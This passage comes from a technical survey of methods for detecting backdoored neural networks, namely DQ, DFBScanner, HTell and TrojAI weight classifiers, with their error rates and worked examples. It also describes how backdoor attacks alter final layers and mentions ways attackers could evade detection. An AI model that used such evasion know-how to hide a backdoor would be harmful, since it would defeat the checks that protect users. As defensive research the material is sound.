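An unusually low clean row also makes the test less sensitive, because it widens the range. If the smallest average were −40 instead of −12, Q would be 14/49, or 0.29, and the model would pass even though the target's average was still 14 above the next highest.

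Dixon proposed variants of the test for both situations. One leaves the smallest value out of the range. In the example with the −40, it gives 14 / (9 − (−10)), or 0.74, against a 95% cutoff of 0.554. Another looks for a pair of outliers by measuring the gap between the largest and third-largest values. With two targets at 8 and 9, it gives 15/21, or 0.71, against a cutoff of 0.608. In each example, the variant catches the backdoor that the simple test missed.

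Fields and colleagues used only the simplest form of the test. A defender doesn't know in advance how many target classes there are or whether a clean row has an abnormally low average weight, so they would have to try several variants on every model, which raises the number of false alarms.

### Polygons and photo filters

The main experiment used 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from the TrojAI programme. They came from seven network families, including ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and VGG. The attacks poisoned 2% to 50% of the training data. In some backdoored models, the trigger was a single-colour polygon that covered 2% to 25% of the object. In the others, it was an Instagram filter applied to the whole image.

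The target's row usually looked different from the rest, but not always in the same way. In two of the three example models that Fields and colleagues show, many weights had moved from negative values to small positive ones. In the third, the whole distribution had shifted slightly to the right, which produced more large positive weights. Both changes raise the average, so Fields and colleagues chose it as the statistic.

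The table gives the error rates at several thresholds. A higher threshold flags fewer models of both kinds.

| Trigger | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2% |
| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

With a threshold of 0.38, DQ missed 2% of the models backdoored with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At almost the same rate of false alarms, it missed about one in five of the models with filter triggers. The paper's introduction reports only the polygon result, 98% detected with under 4% false alarms, as if it covered the whole collection of models.

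The paper gives two different miss rates for the filter models. According to the text, a threshold of 0.3 misses 2% of them and flags 9% of the clean models, but the table shows a miss rate of 16.3% at a false alarm rate of 9.0%. The workshop poster by Fields and colleagues reports 85% accuracy at 9% false positives, which is close to the table.

The 2% is almost certainly a mistake. DQ missed 1.0% of the polygon models at nearly the same threshold, so if it had missed only 2% of the filter models, the two triggers would have been about equally easy to detect. But the paper says that more filter models than polygon models had low Q values.

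A detection rate of about 84% on filters was still a good result for a method that only averages some weights. Neural Cleanse detected far fewer filter models in the FreeEagle experiments, although those were different models. Fields and colleagues picked their thresholds from the error rates on the models they were testing, which a defender with one suspicious model can't do. The result would probably have been a little worse with a threshold fixed beforehand.

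The Q value tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.51 for filters but only 0.27 for polygons. Fields and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between a reliable trigger and one that is hard to detect. The evidence for this is weak for polygons, where the amount of poisoning accounts for about 7% of the variation in Q (the square of 0.27). An attacker who knows about DQ can also train the model to keep the target class's average weight low.

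### Traffic signs with very uneven classes

Fields and colleagues also trained 20 clean and 40 backdoored models of their own on German traffic signs, all with the same small convolutional network. Across the backdoored models, they varied the target class, the trigger's position and size (from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels), and the share of poisoned data (from 10% to 50%). Every backdoored model had a higher Q than every clean one, so a single threshold could separate them without errors.

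This test is much narrower than the TrojAI one because the models differ in little except the attack. All the triggers were also within the range of sizes that Neural Cleanse could handle on the same dataset.

The experiment is more useful for checking the effect of class size. Poisoning adds images to the target class and, judging from the update rule, extra images alone might raise a row's average. The traffic-sign data is very uneven, with 210 training images for class 0 and 2,250 for class 3. No row stood out in the two clean models that Fields and colleagues plotted, so the imbalance alone didn't produce an outlier. In the two backdoored models, one targeting class 0 and the other class 3, the target's average was a clear outlier.

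They conclude that the signature doesn't depend on how the training data is distributed. Four models are few for such a general claim, but the results on the clean ones are reassuring, since uneven class sizes may have caused MM-BD's false alarms on the same dataset.

### Faces and spoken words

In the experiments so far, the attacker picked a trigger and trained the network on poisoned data from scratch. TrojanNN, a 2017 attack, starts with a trained network instead. It picks neurons in a middle layer that strongly influence the output, builds a trigger that activates them as much as possible, and retrains only the layers after them. This changes the network less, so the attack is generally harder to detect.

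The attack's creators had published several backdoored models along with clean versions, and Fields and colleagues examined their final layers. Two were face-recognition networks with about 2,000 classes, one with a square as its trigger and one with a watermark. In both, the target class's average weight was far above all the others. The two plots look almost identical, which Fields and colleagues attribute partly to both networks starting from the same pretrained model, so the pair is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

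They also looked at two speech-recognition networks. The attacker's backdoor used neurons in the fourth convolutional layer of one and in the first fully connected layer of the other. The target class's average weight was an outlier in both, but it had risen almost twice as much in the second.

Fields and colleagues use their derivation to explain the difference. TrojanNN freezes every layer before the chosen neurons. If those neurons are late in the network, the feature-extracting layers don't change, and a triggered recording keeps more of the original word's features. The target's row then receives more of the other classes' features, as the derivation requires. If the neurons are early, retraining can change how the network extracts features, and the later layers may receive less of the original word.

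### The age-recognition model

DQ failed on one of the published models, which estimates a person's age from a photograph. The attack changed the final layer in the usual way, raising the target class's average weight and lowering the other classes' averages. But the increase was smaller than in the other models, and the target's average had been abnormally low in the clean network.

Suppose the clean model's row averages lay between −4 and 4 thousandths, except for the target's, at −30. An attack that raised the target's average by 12 thousandths would leave it at −18, still far below the rest. DQ would compare the two highest rows, neither of which is related to the backdoor. Testing for low outliers as well wouldn't help, because that test would also flag the clean model.

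The derivation describes how far training moves a row, but DQ uses only the row's final values. Fields and colleagues could observe the movement because they had the clean version of the network. A defender who had the clean version could use it instead of the suspect network.

The starting weights matter much less when the attacker trains from scratch. By default, the PyTorch software library fills a final layer with 512 inputs with random weights between −0.044 and 0.044. Positive and negative values mostly cancel, so a row's average typically starts within about 0.001 or 0.002 of zero. In a pretrained network, each row starts with the weights from its earlier training. Attacks that modify finished models are therefore more likely to produce the failure seen in the age-recognition model.

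## DFBScanner and HTell: checking the head in milliseconds

In the age-recognition model, the attack raised the target's average weight, but it was still the lowest of any class. DFBScanner and HTell address a broader weakness of DQ, which is that in many networks a backdoor hardly raises the average. Both detectors appeared in May 2026, and Yinbo Yu is the first author of both papers. DFBScanner reads only the final layer, as DQ does, but combines up to 62 measurements of it. HTell feeds random vectors into the head and checks whether one class receives too much of the probability. Neither computes gradients. DFBScanner takes about 1 millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, and HTell takes about 13 on a graphics card.

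### What a backdoor requires of the final layer

Recall that an attack on target class t succeeds on a triggered image with features h + δ if

(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ, for every other class j

Suppose the network, ignoring biases, scores a clean stop sign 8 points higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". The first term is then −8, so the other two terms must add up to at least 10 to reach a margin of 2.

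The target row's part of the trigger term is

w_t·δ = ‖w_t‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos φ

where ‖w_t‖ is the length of the row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and φ is the angle between them. If the row has length 1, the shift has length 10 and cos φ is 0.1, the product is 1. Training can raise it to 4 by making the row four times as long. It can also turn the row towards δ until cos φ is 0.4, which may take changes to only a few weights. Or it can raise the target's bias, which adds directly to the logit.

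A row's length, direction or bias can change without changing its average. If the positive and negative weights in a row cancel out, doubling them all doubles the row's length and leaves the average at zero. Turning a row can raise some weights and lower others by the same total, and the average doesn't include the bias.

Poisoned images raise the bias for the same reason they raise the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to b_t is p_t − 1, so each step on a poisoned image raises the bias by η(1 − p_t). The network gave the poisoned stop sign a probability of 0.08 for "speed limit", so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the speed-limit bias by 0.092.

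A raised bias can't carry a backdoor alone, however, because it helps the target equally on clean and triggered images. If the network also classifies the clean stop sign correctly with a margin of Δ, the MM-BD argument for a linear model applies, because the final layer is linear. The biases cancel, which leaves (w_t − w_s)·δ ≥ 2Δ, so the trigger must move the logits through the weights. The bias can still give the target a higher score on every image, so that its row doesn't need large products with the features of the other classes. Fields and colleagues expected a high average because of those products.

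In the HTell paper, Yu and colleagues add that δ tends to be nearly perpendicular to the features of clean images, so cos φ starts close to zero and training has to make large changes to compensate. Among other work, they rely on *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which supports the point only indirectly because it measures the gradients that train the network on triggered and on clean images, not the latent features. For a patch trigger on ResNet-18, the angle between the two gradients was about 79° at the end of training.

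The table shows an invented final layer with four classes and four latent features, in which "speed limit" is the target.

| Class | Weights | Average | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| Warning | −0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| Yield | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.075 | 0.33 |
| Speed limit | 0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.100 | 0.88 |

A trigger that shifts the features by (1, −1, 1, 0) adds 1.5 to the logit for "speed limit" and at most 0.4 to any other. DQ would examine "warning", which has the largest average, and find nothing unusual. The speed-limit row is more than twice as long as any other.

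### Where real networks put the change

In the DFBScanner paper, Yu and colleagues examined the final layers of seven backdoored CIFAR-10 models with various networks and triggers, all with "deer" as the target. Three of the models had a clearly raised target row, as DQ expects. A ResNet-18 with a blended trigger did not, but its target had the largest bias of the ten classes. The weights in its target row had an ordinary median but the highest upper quartile of any class.

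Two PreActResNet-18 models (a ResNet variant that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution) differed. They were backdoored with BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image, and ISSBA, which hides a different trigger in each image. In both models, the target row had a longer and thicker tail of low weights, which lowers its average.

Yu and colleagues attribute the variety to the size of δ. When the trigger moves the latent features far from those of clean images, training turns the target class's row towards δ and lengthens it. When δ is small, lengthening the row helps little, so training adjusts a few weights in the direction of δ or raises the bias. Softmax complicates both cases because raising one class's logit lowers the probability of all the others, and the weights and biases have to adjust together.

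In a test in the HTell paper, DQ's performance depended strongly on the network. Yu and colleagues used eight patch triggers and several target classes, and tuned DQ's threshold for each combination of network and dataset. The false positive rate was 10% or less in every case.

| Network | Latent features | CIFAR-10 models caught (of 32) | Traffic-sign models caught (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Never negative | 32 | 40 |
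| ResNet-18 | Never negative | 31 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | Never negative | 1 | 18 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Positive and negative | 19 | 31 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Positive and negative | 0 | 0 |

DQ's derivation assumes that features are never negative, and DQ failed completely on one of the two networks that break this assumption. But it also missed nearly all the VGG-16 models on CIFAR-10, where the assumption holds. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers at the end, and the backdoor may leave much of its trace in the earlier ones.

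### Twelve measurements per class

Since the trace can appear in different places, DFBScanner takes several measurements, which Yu and colleagues call indicators. Each gives one number per class.

| Group | Indicator | What it measures for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Weight mean | Average of the row, as in DQ |
| | Absolute weight mean | The same average without its sign |
| | Variance | How widely the weights vary around their average |
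| | Standard deviation | Square root of the variance |
| Geometry | L1 norm | Average size of the weights, ignoring their signs |
| | L2 norm | Length of the row |
| | Weight energy | Average squared weight, put through a softmax across the classes |
| Bias | Bias | The class's bias |
| | Weights plus bias | Sum of all the weights and the bias |
| | Average plus bias | Weight mean and bias, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then added |
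| Structure | Weight similarity | Average cosine distance between the row and the other rows |
| | Weight certainty | One minus a rescaled K / (K + sum of the row's weights), for K classes |

Weight certainty comes from research on measuring a network's uncertainty. Yu and colleagues reason that poisoned images teach the network a simple, overconfident link between trigger and target, which should make the target's certainty unusually high.

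The twelve indicators give only about nine different rankings of the classes. The variance and the standard deviation always give the same order. The L2 norm and weight energy also match each other, because the average squared weight is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of weights, and softmax preserves the order. Weight certainty rises with the sum of the row's weights, so it normally gives the same ranking as DQ's average.

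DFBScanner then adds four versions of each indicator, which measure how far each class lies from the rest. For a class with the value I, they are

- the z-score, (I − mean) / standard deviation
- the normalised absolute difference, |I − mean| / (largest − smallest)
- the upper bound, I − Q3 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)
- the lower bound, Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) − I

Here the mean, standard deviation and quartiles Q1 and Q3 are calculated over the classes' values. The bounds follow a standard rule for outliers, and a positive result means the value is outside the normal range. For the lengths in the four-class example, "speed limit" has a z-score of 1.7, close to the highest possible with four values. Its normalised absolute difference is 0.71, and its value exceeds the upper bound by 0.10.

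With the original values, this makes five versions of each of the twelve indicators, or 60. The last two come from adding the rescaled z-scores of the weight mean and the bias, and from taking the normalised absolute difference of that sum. The total is 62. (The paper announces 13 basic indicators but lists twelve, and only twelve gives 62.)

### Choosing which indicators to use

For any one model, the z-score and the upper bound rank the classes in the same order as the original indicator, and the lower bound reverses that order. Averaging all 62 indicators can therefore add noise or cancel a real signal. Yu and colleagues instead look for the smallest set that works best on reference models with known backdoors.

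Yu and colleagues use four standard methods to select indicators. An isolation forest looks for unusual values without knowing which models have backdoors. Mutual information measures how much an indicator reveals about whether a model has a backdoor. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty fits a weighted sum of the indicators and pushes the weights of unhelpful ones to zero. Recursive feature elimination repeatedly drops the least useful indicator. They compare the resulting sets by F1 score, which penalises both missed backdoors and false alarms.

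They ran the selection once across all the models, once per dataset, and once for each combination of network and dataset. The table gives the results on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models.

| Indicators | TPR | FPR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 95.9% | 4.2% | 728 ms |
| One set for all models (55 indicators) | 96.3% | 2.9% | 720 ms |
| One set per dataset | 96.8% | 1.9% | 133 ms |
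| One set per network and dataset | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.1 ms |

Selecting indicators makes DFBScanner only slightly more accurate but far faster. Most of the time saved is on the 200-class TinyImageNet models, where computing all 62 indicators takes almost three seconds. Even without selection, the indicators detect nearly 96% of the backdoored models.

The false positive rate of 1.0% is probably an underestimate. It comes from two false alarms among 210 clean models, and the rate rose to 4.2% when Yu and colleagues tested the same configuration on a larger collection with 382 clean models.

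### Comparing a model with its clean counterparts

DFBScanner scales the chosen indicators to between 0 and 1 and averages them to get a score for each class. Yu and colleagues found that flagging a model whenever its highest score passed a threshold, as DQ does with Q, caused many false alarms, because the scale of the scores varies between triggers and some classes score high even in clean models.

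Instead, DFBScanner compares the whole list of scores with the average list from clean models of the same kind. It uses the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means that the scores have the same proportions. (The formula in the paper omits the square roots that turn sums of squares into lengths, which is probably a misprint.)

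Suppose the clean models for a five-class task have average scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. A new clean model with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 has a similarity of 0.99 to these averages. A suspect model with scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 has a similarity of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.95, DFBScanner flags the suspect and names the third class as the target because it has the highest score.

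This comparison corrects for a class that always scores high, such as a traffic sign with far more training images than the others, because the clean average is also high for that class. The defender therefore needs clean reference models for the same classes.

The comparison also works on all-to-all backdoors. These change every row, so no class necessarily stands out, but the list of scores still differs from a clean model's. DFBScanner caught all 120 all-to-all models in the test, which covered six networks and ten triggers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but it can't usefully name a target for them.

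### Which indicators carry the signal

Yu and colleagues tested each indicator on 780 backdoored models by checking how often the class with the highest value was the true target. The L2 norm and weight energy did best on most networks. The two rank the classes identically, so they count as one result. Their success fits the inequality, because lengthening the target's row is one of the most direct ways to increase its response to the trigger.

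The best single indicator named the right class in 94.3% of the traffic-sign models, 89.3% of the TinyImageNet models and 67.3% of the CIFAR-10 models. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. Yu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to plant through small local changes when the final layer has many rows. DQ's average and the bias gave limited results on their own, and combining more of the best indicators improved accuracy.

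Length can also reveal attacks such as TBT and HPT, which flip a few stored bits in the final layer of a finished model. Yu and colleagues found that either the L2 norm or the weight energy alone was enough to separate these models from clean ones and identify the target, but the average weight was not. DFBScanner caught all 40 of the attacked models and flagged none of the 20 clean ones.

### Two networks where DFBScanner struggles

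On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner's TPR was between 96% and 100% for four of the six networks, but 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for CNN6, a small network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On traffic signs, its TPR was 96.5% for VGG-16 and 98.6% for CNN6.

Yu and colleagues attribute this problem to the backdoor being diluted across layers. Both networks end in several fully connected layers, and training can spread the backdoor over all of them, but DFBScanner reads only the last. They think having only ten classes makes the problem worse and having more classes reduces it.

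The results on handwritten digits don't fit this explanation well. Those models also have ten classes and several fully connected layers, yet DFBScanner caught all 20 of them. They were an easier test in one respect, since they all had a simple patch trigger, but patches didn't make CNN6 any easier on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on that dataset with eight kinds of patch, DFBScanner caught 8 of 32 backdoored CNN6 models, while MM-BD caught 14. On traffic signs, DFBScanner caught all 40 CNN6 models. Both the network and the dataset seem to matter, but the experiments don't show which feature of CIFAR-10 causes the difficulty.

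### HTell: random vectors through the head

HTell measures the combined effect of all the changes a backdoor makes to the head, so there is no need to guess which layer or which property of the weights holds the trace. The head divides the space of latent vectors into regions, one for each class. A backdoor that works on every class has to draw triggered features from all over that space into the target's region, and Yu and colleagues argue that this enlarges or distorts the region. A random vector is then more likely to land in it.

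Su and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect by running models on a grid of points in the plane that passes through three clean images, such as a frog, a ship and a dog. In clean models, the three images' classes covered much of the plane, but in backdoored models those areas shrank and the target class filled most of the space around them. The researchers' detector, Model X-ray, measures how much of the plane each class covers. It needs clean images and the model's predicted labels, but not its probabilities.

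*ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) uses no real images. It adds strong random noise to the activations of every layer, feeds in random inputs and counts how often the network predicts each class. Backdoored models predicted the target class almost every time, while clean models' predictions were more spread out. The effect was weaker in small networks. On traffic signs, the score measuring how evenly predictions were spread across classes was about 0.48 for clean models, 0.253 for a backdoored network with six convolutional layers and 0.003 for one with nine.

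HTell applies the noise only at the head. It draws a batch of random latent vectors, which Yu and colleagues call probes, and runs them through the head to get a probability for each class. It then averages these probabilities over all the probes, which gives each class an average confidence:

r_i = (1/N) Σ_n p_i(h_n), for N probes h_1 to h_N

The averages add up to one, so with ten classes a balanced head would give each class 0.1. If the largest average is above a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target. Yu and colleagues used reference models to set the threshold for each kind of network. In one experiment the thresholds were 0.179 for a task with ten classes and 0.081 for traffic signs, where a balanced head would give each of the 43 classes about 0.023.

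HTell runs each probe forward once and never adjusts it, so it needs no gradients. Each output contains the scores of all the classes. The defender can run HTell without reading the weights, as long as they can feed vectors into the head and see the logits.

To check the idea, Yu and colleagues planted eight backdoors in GoogLeNet models trained on CIFAR-10 and looked at the target class's logit. It was much higher for random probes than for clean images of other classes, and close to its value for images of the target class or images with the trigger.

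### Uniform or Gaussian noise

The probes must resemble real latent vectors, which differ between networks. HTell first runs 32 images of random pixels through the backbone to find the range of its activations. If none is negative, as in ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, HTell sets each entry of a probe to a random number between 0 and 1. If the activations have both signs, as in EfficientNet and PreActResNet-18, it draws each entry from a normal distribution centered on zero. The standard deviation σ of this distribution is at least a third of the largest activation observed, so that nearly all the observed range lies within three standard deviations.

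SqueezeNet is an exception because it has no fully connected layer at the end. Its head is a convolution followed by a ReLU and an averaging step, and the averaging smooths out small differences between uniform probes. HTell therefore uses Gaussian probes with a larger spread for SqueezeNet, even though its latent features are never negative.

The choice of noise matters a great deal. The table gives TPR and FPR for both kinds on four networks.

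| Network | TPR, uniform | TPR, Gaussian | FPR, uniform | FPR, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 75.0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 57.1% | 98.1% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| EfficientNet | 62.5% | 96.8% | 10% | 0% |

With uniform probes, the true positive rate on EfficientNet falls from 96.8% to 62.5%, and the false positive rate rises from 0% to 10%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how well the probes match the shape of the latent space.

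A calculation for a head with a single linear layer suggests a more specific reason. If every entry of h is uniform between 0 and 1, the average logit of class i is its bias plus half the sum of its weights, and the logit varies around that average in proportion to the norm of the class's weight row. The logits from uniform probes therefore depend on the row's average weight, bias and norm together. With 512 latent features, raising a row's average weight by 0.01 raises its average logit by about 2.6.

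If the probe entries are Gaussian around zero, positive and negative values cancel, so the average logit is just the bias, and the spread is σ times the row's norm. These probes ignore the row's average, so in a ResNet-18 they miss the signal that DQ relies on, which explains their lower TPR. In a network with features of both signs, the average carries little information about the backdoor, so uniform probes mostly add ordinary differences between rows to the measurement.

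In the four-class example, uniform probes give average logits of 0.20 for "stop", 0.25 for "warning", 0.15 for "yield" and 0.20 for "speed limit", so the target, "speed limit", doesn't stand out. With Gaussian probes, all four averages are zero, but the "speed limit" logit varies more than twice as widely as any other. Once σ is large enough, that logit is often far above the rest, and softmax then gives the class most of the probability. A long row's logit is negative about half the time, so it can't be the largest on every probe, but an average confidence approaching 0.5 is still well above the 0.25 of a balanced four-class head.

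The exact value of σ matters less than the type of noise. Yu and colleagues report stable results over a moderate range of values, as long as the probes cover the activations the network produces.

### Average confidence and the alternatives

HTell uses average confidence for most networks, but for PreActResNet-18 it uses the class probability norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that a class receives across the probes. The norm gives more weight to a few very confident responses. If a class gets a probability of 0.2 on each of ten probes, its norm is 0.63. If it gets 1 on two of them and 0 on the rest, its average is the same but its norm is 1.41. Yu and colleagues expect this to help when the backdoored head responds only to probes that point in certain directions.

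They compared both with two simpler choices, the share of probes assigned to each class and the single highest logit that a class reaches.

| Statistic | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 99.0% | 5.2% |
| Class probability norm | 98.5% | 2.1% |
| Share of probes | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| Highest logit | 83.7% | 13.0% |

The highest logit depends on a single extreme probe, which may be why it does worst. Yu and colleagues favour average confidence because it has the highest true positive rate. For a defender who screens many models, the norm may be the better default because it misses only slightly more backdoors and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. Most of the difference in false alarms comes from CIFAR-10, where average confidence flagged 10.9% of the clean models and the norm flagged 3.4%.

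A weaker backdoor also produces a weaker response. In a test with three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models when Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, 46 when they poisoned 5%, and 43 when they poisoned 1%. It raised one false alarm among 60 clean models.

HTell's success in the self-supervised setting, where the attacker's backdoor is in the encoder, is harder to explain. It caught 119 of 120 backdoored models and flagged none of the 60 clean ones, although it only examined the classifier that the user had trained. Poisoned gradients can't have raised the target's weights and bias, because the attacker never trains the classifier. Yu and colleagues say that the encoder still distorts the target's decision region. If many of the test classifiers shared an encoder, though, HTell could be detecting that encoder's effect on them rather than a general sign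 of a backdoor.

### When no single class stands out

An all-to-all attack changes all the regions without necessarily making any of them larger than the others. A clean-label attack may not give its target an unusually large region either. Testing the largest average confidence can therefore miss both kinds of backdoor.

For these cases Yu and colleagues built a variant called HTell-SIM. It lists the average confidences of all the classes and uses cosine similarity to compare them with the average list from clean models, as DFBScanner does with its scores. A low similarity suggests a backdoor, though the formula in the paper flags a model when the similarity is above the threshold, which looks like a reversed sign. HTell-SIM reports whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the target.

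It caught 693 of 700 models with all-to-all backdoors, which covered seven network architectures and ten triggers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models. Of the seven backdoored models it missed, five were PreActResNet-18 and two were GoogLeNet, all trained on CIFAR-10.

To see how much the random probes contribute, the same experiment compared each model with its clean counterparts using DQ's row averages instead. This version caught 550 of the 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 66 of the 210 clean ones. On VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 2 of 50, while HTell-SIM caught all 50. Comparing a model with its clean counterparts is therefore not enough, and the choice of what to compare matters more.

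The clean-label test used four attacks. SIG adds a faint wave pattern, LC changes images to move their features closer to the target class's average, Narcissus designs its trigger with the help of a separate model, and DataFree fine-tunes a trained model on substitute images. HTell-SIM caught 86 of the 88 backdoored models, all ResNet-18. It also flagged 3 of the 30 clean models, a sample so small that the 10% false positive rate is only a rough estimate.

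In both tests, a low similarity shows only that a model differs from the clean reference models, and a backdoor is one possible reason. The clean models in these experiments came from the same training procedure as the reference models. A harmless model from a developer who used another optimiser, more augmentation or different class sizes might also look unusual, and the tests don't measure how often that would happen.

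## Classifiers trained on weights: the TrojAI programme and PEFTGuard

DFBScanner and HTell use reference models to choose their settings, but researchers decided beforehand what the detectors would measure. Another approach leaves more of that choice to training. The defender collects many models labelled as clean or backdoored, turns each model's weights into a list of numbers, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the list. The defender doesn't need a theory about where a backdoor leaves its trace, but the classifier can detect a backdoor in a new model only if its trace looks much the same as those in the collection.

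The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020.

### Scoring detectors on hidden models

Research teams competed in rounds, each usually devoted to one kind of model. The organisers trained the models, about half of them with backdoors, and published one set with labels. They kept a second set, the test set, hidden on a server at NIST, the US standards agency. A team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, and the server ran it without a network connection, so the team never saw the hidden models. The organisers used a third set, the holdout set, to check whether a team had gradually fitted its detector to the test set.

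According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers released a total of 19,264 models or tested detectors on them. The first round, in June 2020, provided 1,000 labelled image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and large language models, and often gave teams far fewer examples. A language-model round in April 2024 had 12 models for training and 12 for testing.

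Each detector returned the probability that a model had a backdoor. The organisers first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which gives a large loss to confident mistakes. A probability of 0.999 for a clean model has a loss of 6.9, about the same as ten answers of 0.5 combined. Teams therefore spent much of their time calibrating probabilities, and some clipped the extreme ones. The organisers later made AUC the main measure, because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. But a detector with a perfect AUC can still misclassify models if its threshold is in the wrong place.

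The organisers also tested detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on models from the other two. The ARM-UCSD team, which included the inventors of DQ, did well in the December 2020 round, but its detectors did poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's later detectors worked better across rounds.

### From weights to features

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed statistics of the weights in each layer and, in some cases, each channel. These included the extremes, mean, median and spread, as well as norms and singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The team then trained standard classifiers, such as random forests, on these statistics.

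A backdoor might lower the stable rank, one of the statistics. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 36/9 = 4. If training on a trigger strengthens one direction until its singular value is 6, the stable rank drops to 63/36 = 1.75.

The Perspecta-IUB team, from a US contractor and Indiana University Bloomington, used similar features. For each block of weights, it computed the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, and histograms of the weights and of their absolute values. For convolutional layers, it added the largest singular values. It tried several classifiers on these features, including ROCKET, which applies random filters to them and fits a linear classifier to the output.

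The University of California San Diego entered the final-layer test behind DQ, which needs no trained classifier. The chapter on weight analysis gives no scores for this entry or for Perspecta-IUB's.

A fourth approach listed all of a model's weights and used them as features in a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. With a few hundred example models and millions of weights, such a classifier can fit almost any set of labels by coincidence. The method therefore kept only the 25 blocks of weights that best separated the example models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. It also subtracted the weights of a reference model, which leaves the changes that training made.

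### When neurons change places

Using individual weights as features is a problem because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same outputs, but many weights are in different positions. A classifier that relies on the 4,017th weight would then be using an unrelated one. DQ avoids this problem because the average of a row doesn't depend on the order of its entries.

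Models fine-tuned from the same starting network mostly keep their neurons in the same positions. Models trained from different random weights don't, which makes it hard for a classifier to compare their weights position by position. One remedy is to sort each block of weights from smallest to largest, so that the classifier compares, say, the hundredth-smallest weight in each model. Sorting discards all information about a weight's position in its block. The table shows how sorting affects the logistic regression.

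| Models | Starting weights | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five-layer network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
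| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped in three of the four cases with random starting weights and hurt in all three with pretrained ones, which fits the explanation. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the classifier separated the models perfectly without sorting. Training never reorders the output classes, so some weights and biases in the final layer stay in place, and that may have been enough. The first four rows are rough estimates because each test used only about 25 models.

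The research institute SRI built a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons in the model it examines. On models that detect malicious PDF files, it reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms. ICSI's simpler statistics reached 0.99 in the same round. SRI's network also needs so much memory that a 24 GB graphics card couldn't process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights.

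### Weight classifiers beside trigger reconstruction

The table compares AUCs by round. The last column gives the best result Reese and colleagues list under trigger reconstruction, and a dash means they list none.

| Round | Task of the models | ICSI statistics | Logistic regression | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
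| 12 | Malicious PDF files | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Botnet traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

The results are close in most rounds. SRI got the perfect scores for reinforcement learning by measuring how sensitive each model's choices were to small changes in its observations and training a classifier on those measurements, which isn't trigger reconstruction in the strict sense.

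Rounds 10 and 13 both used object detectors, but logistic regression's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, about chance. The round 10 models had two architectures and one dataset, so the labelled examples closely resembled the hidden models. Round 13 had several datasets and more architectures. ODSCAN, which scored 0.93 in round 13, searches each model for a trigger, so it depends less on the labelled examples resembling the hidden models.

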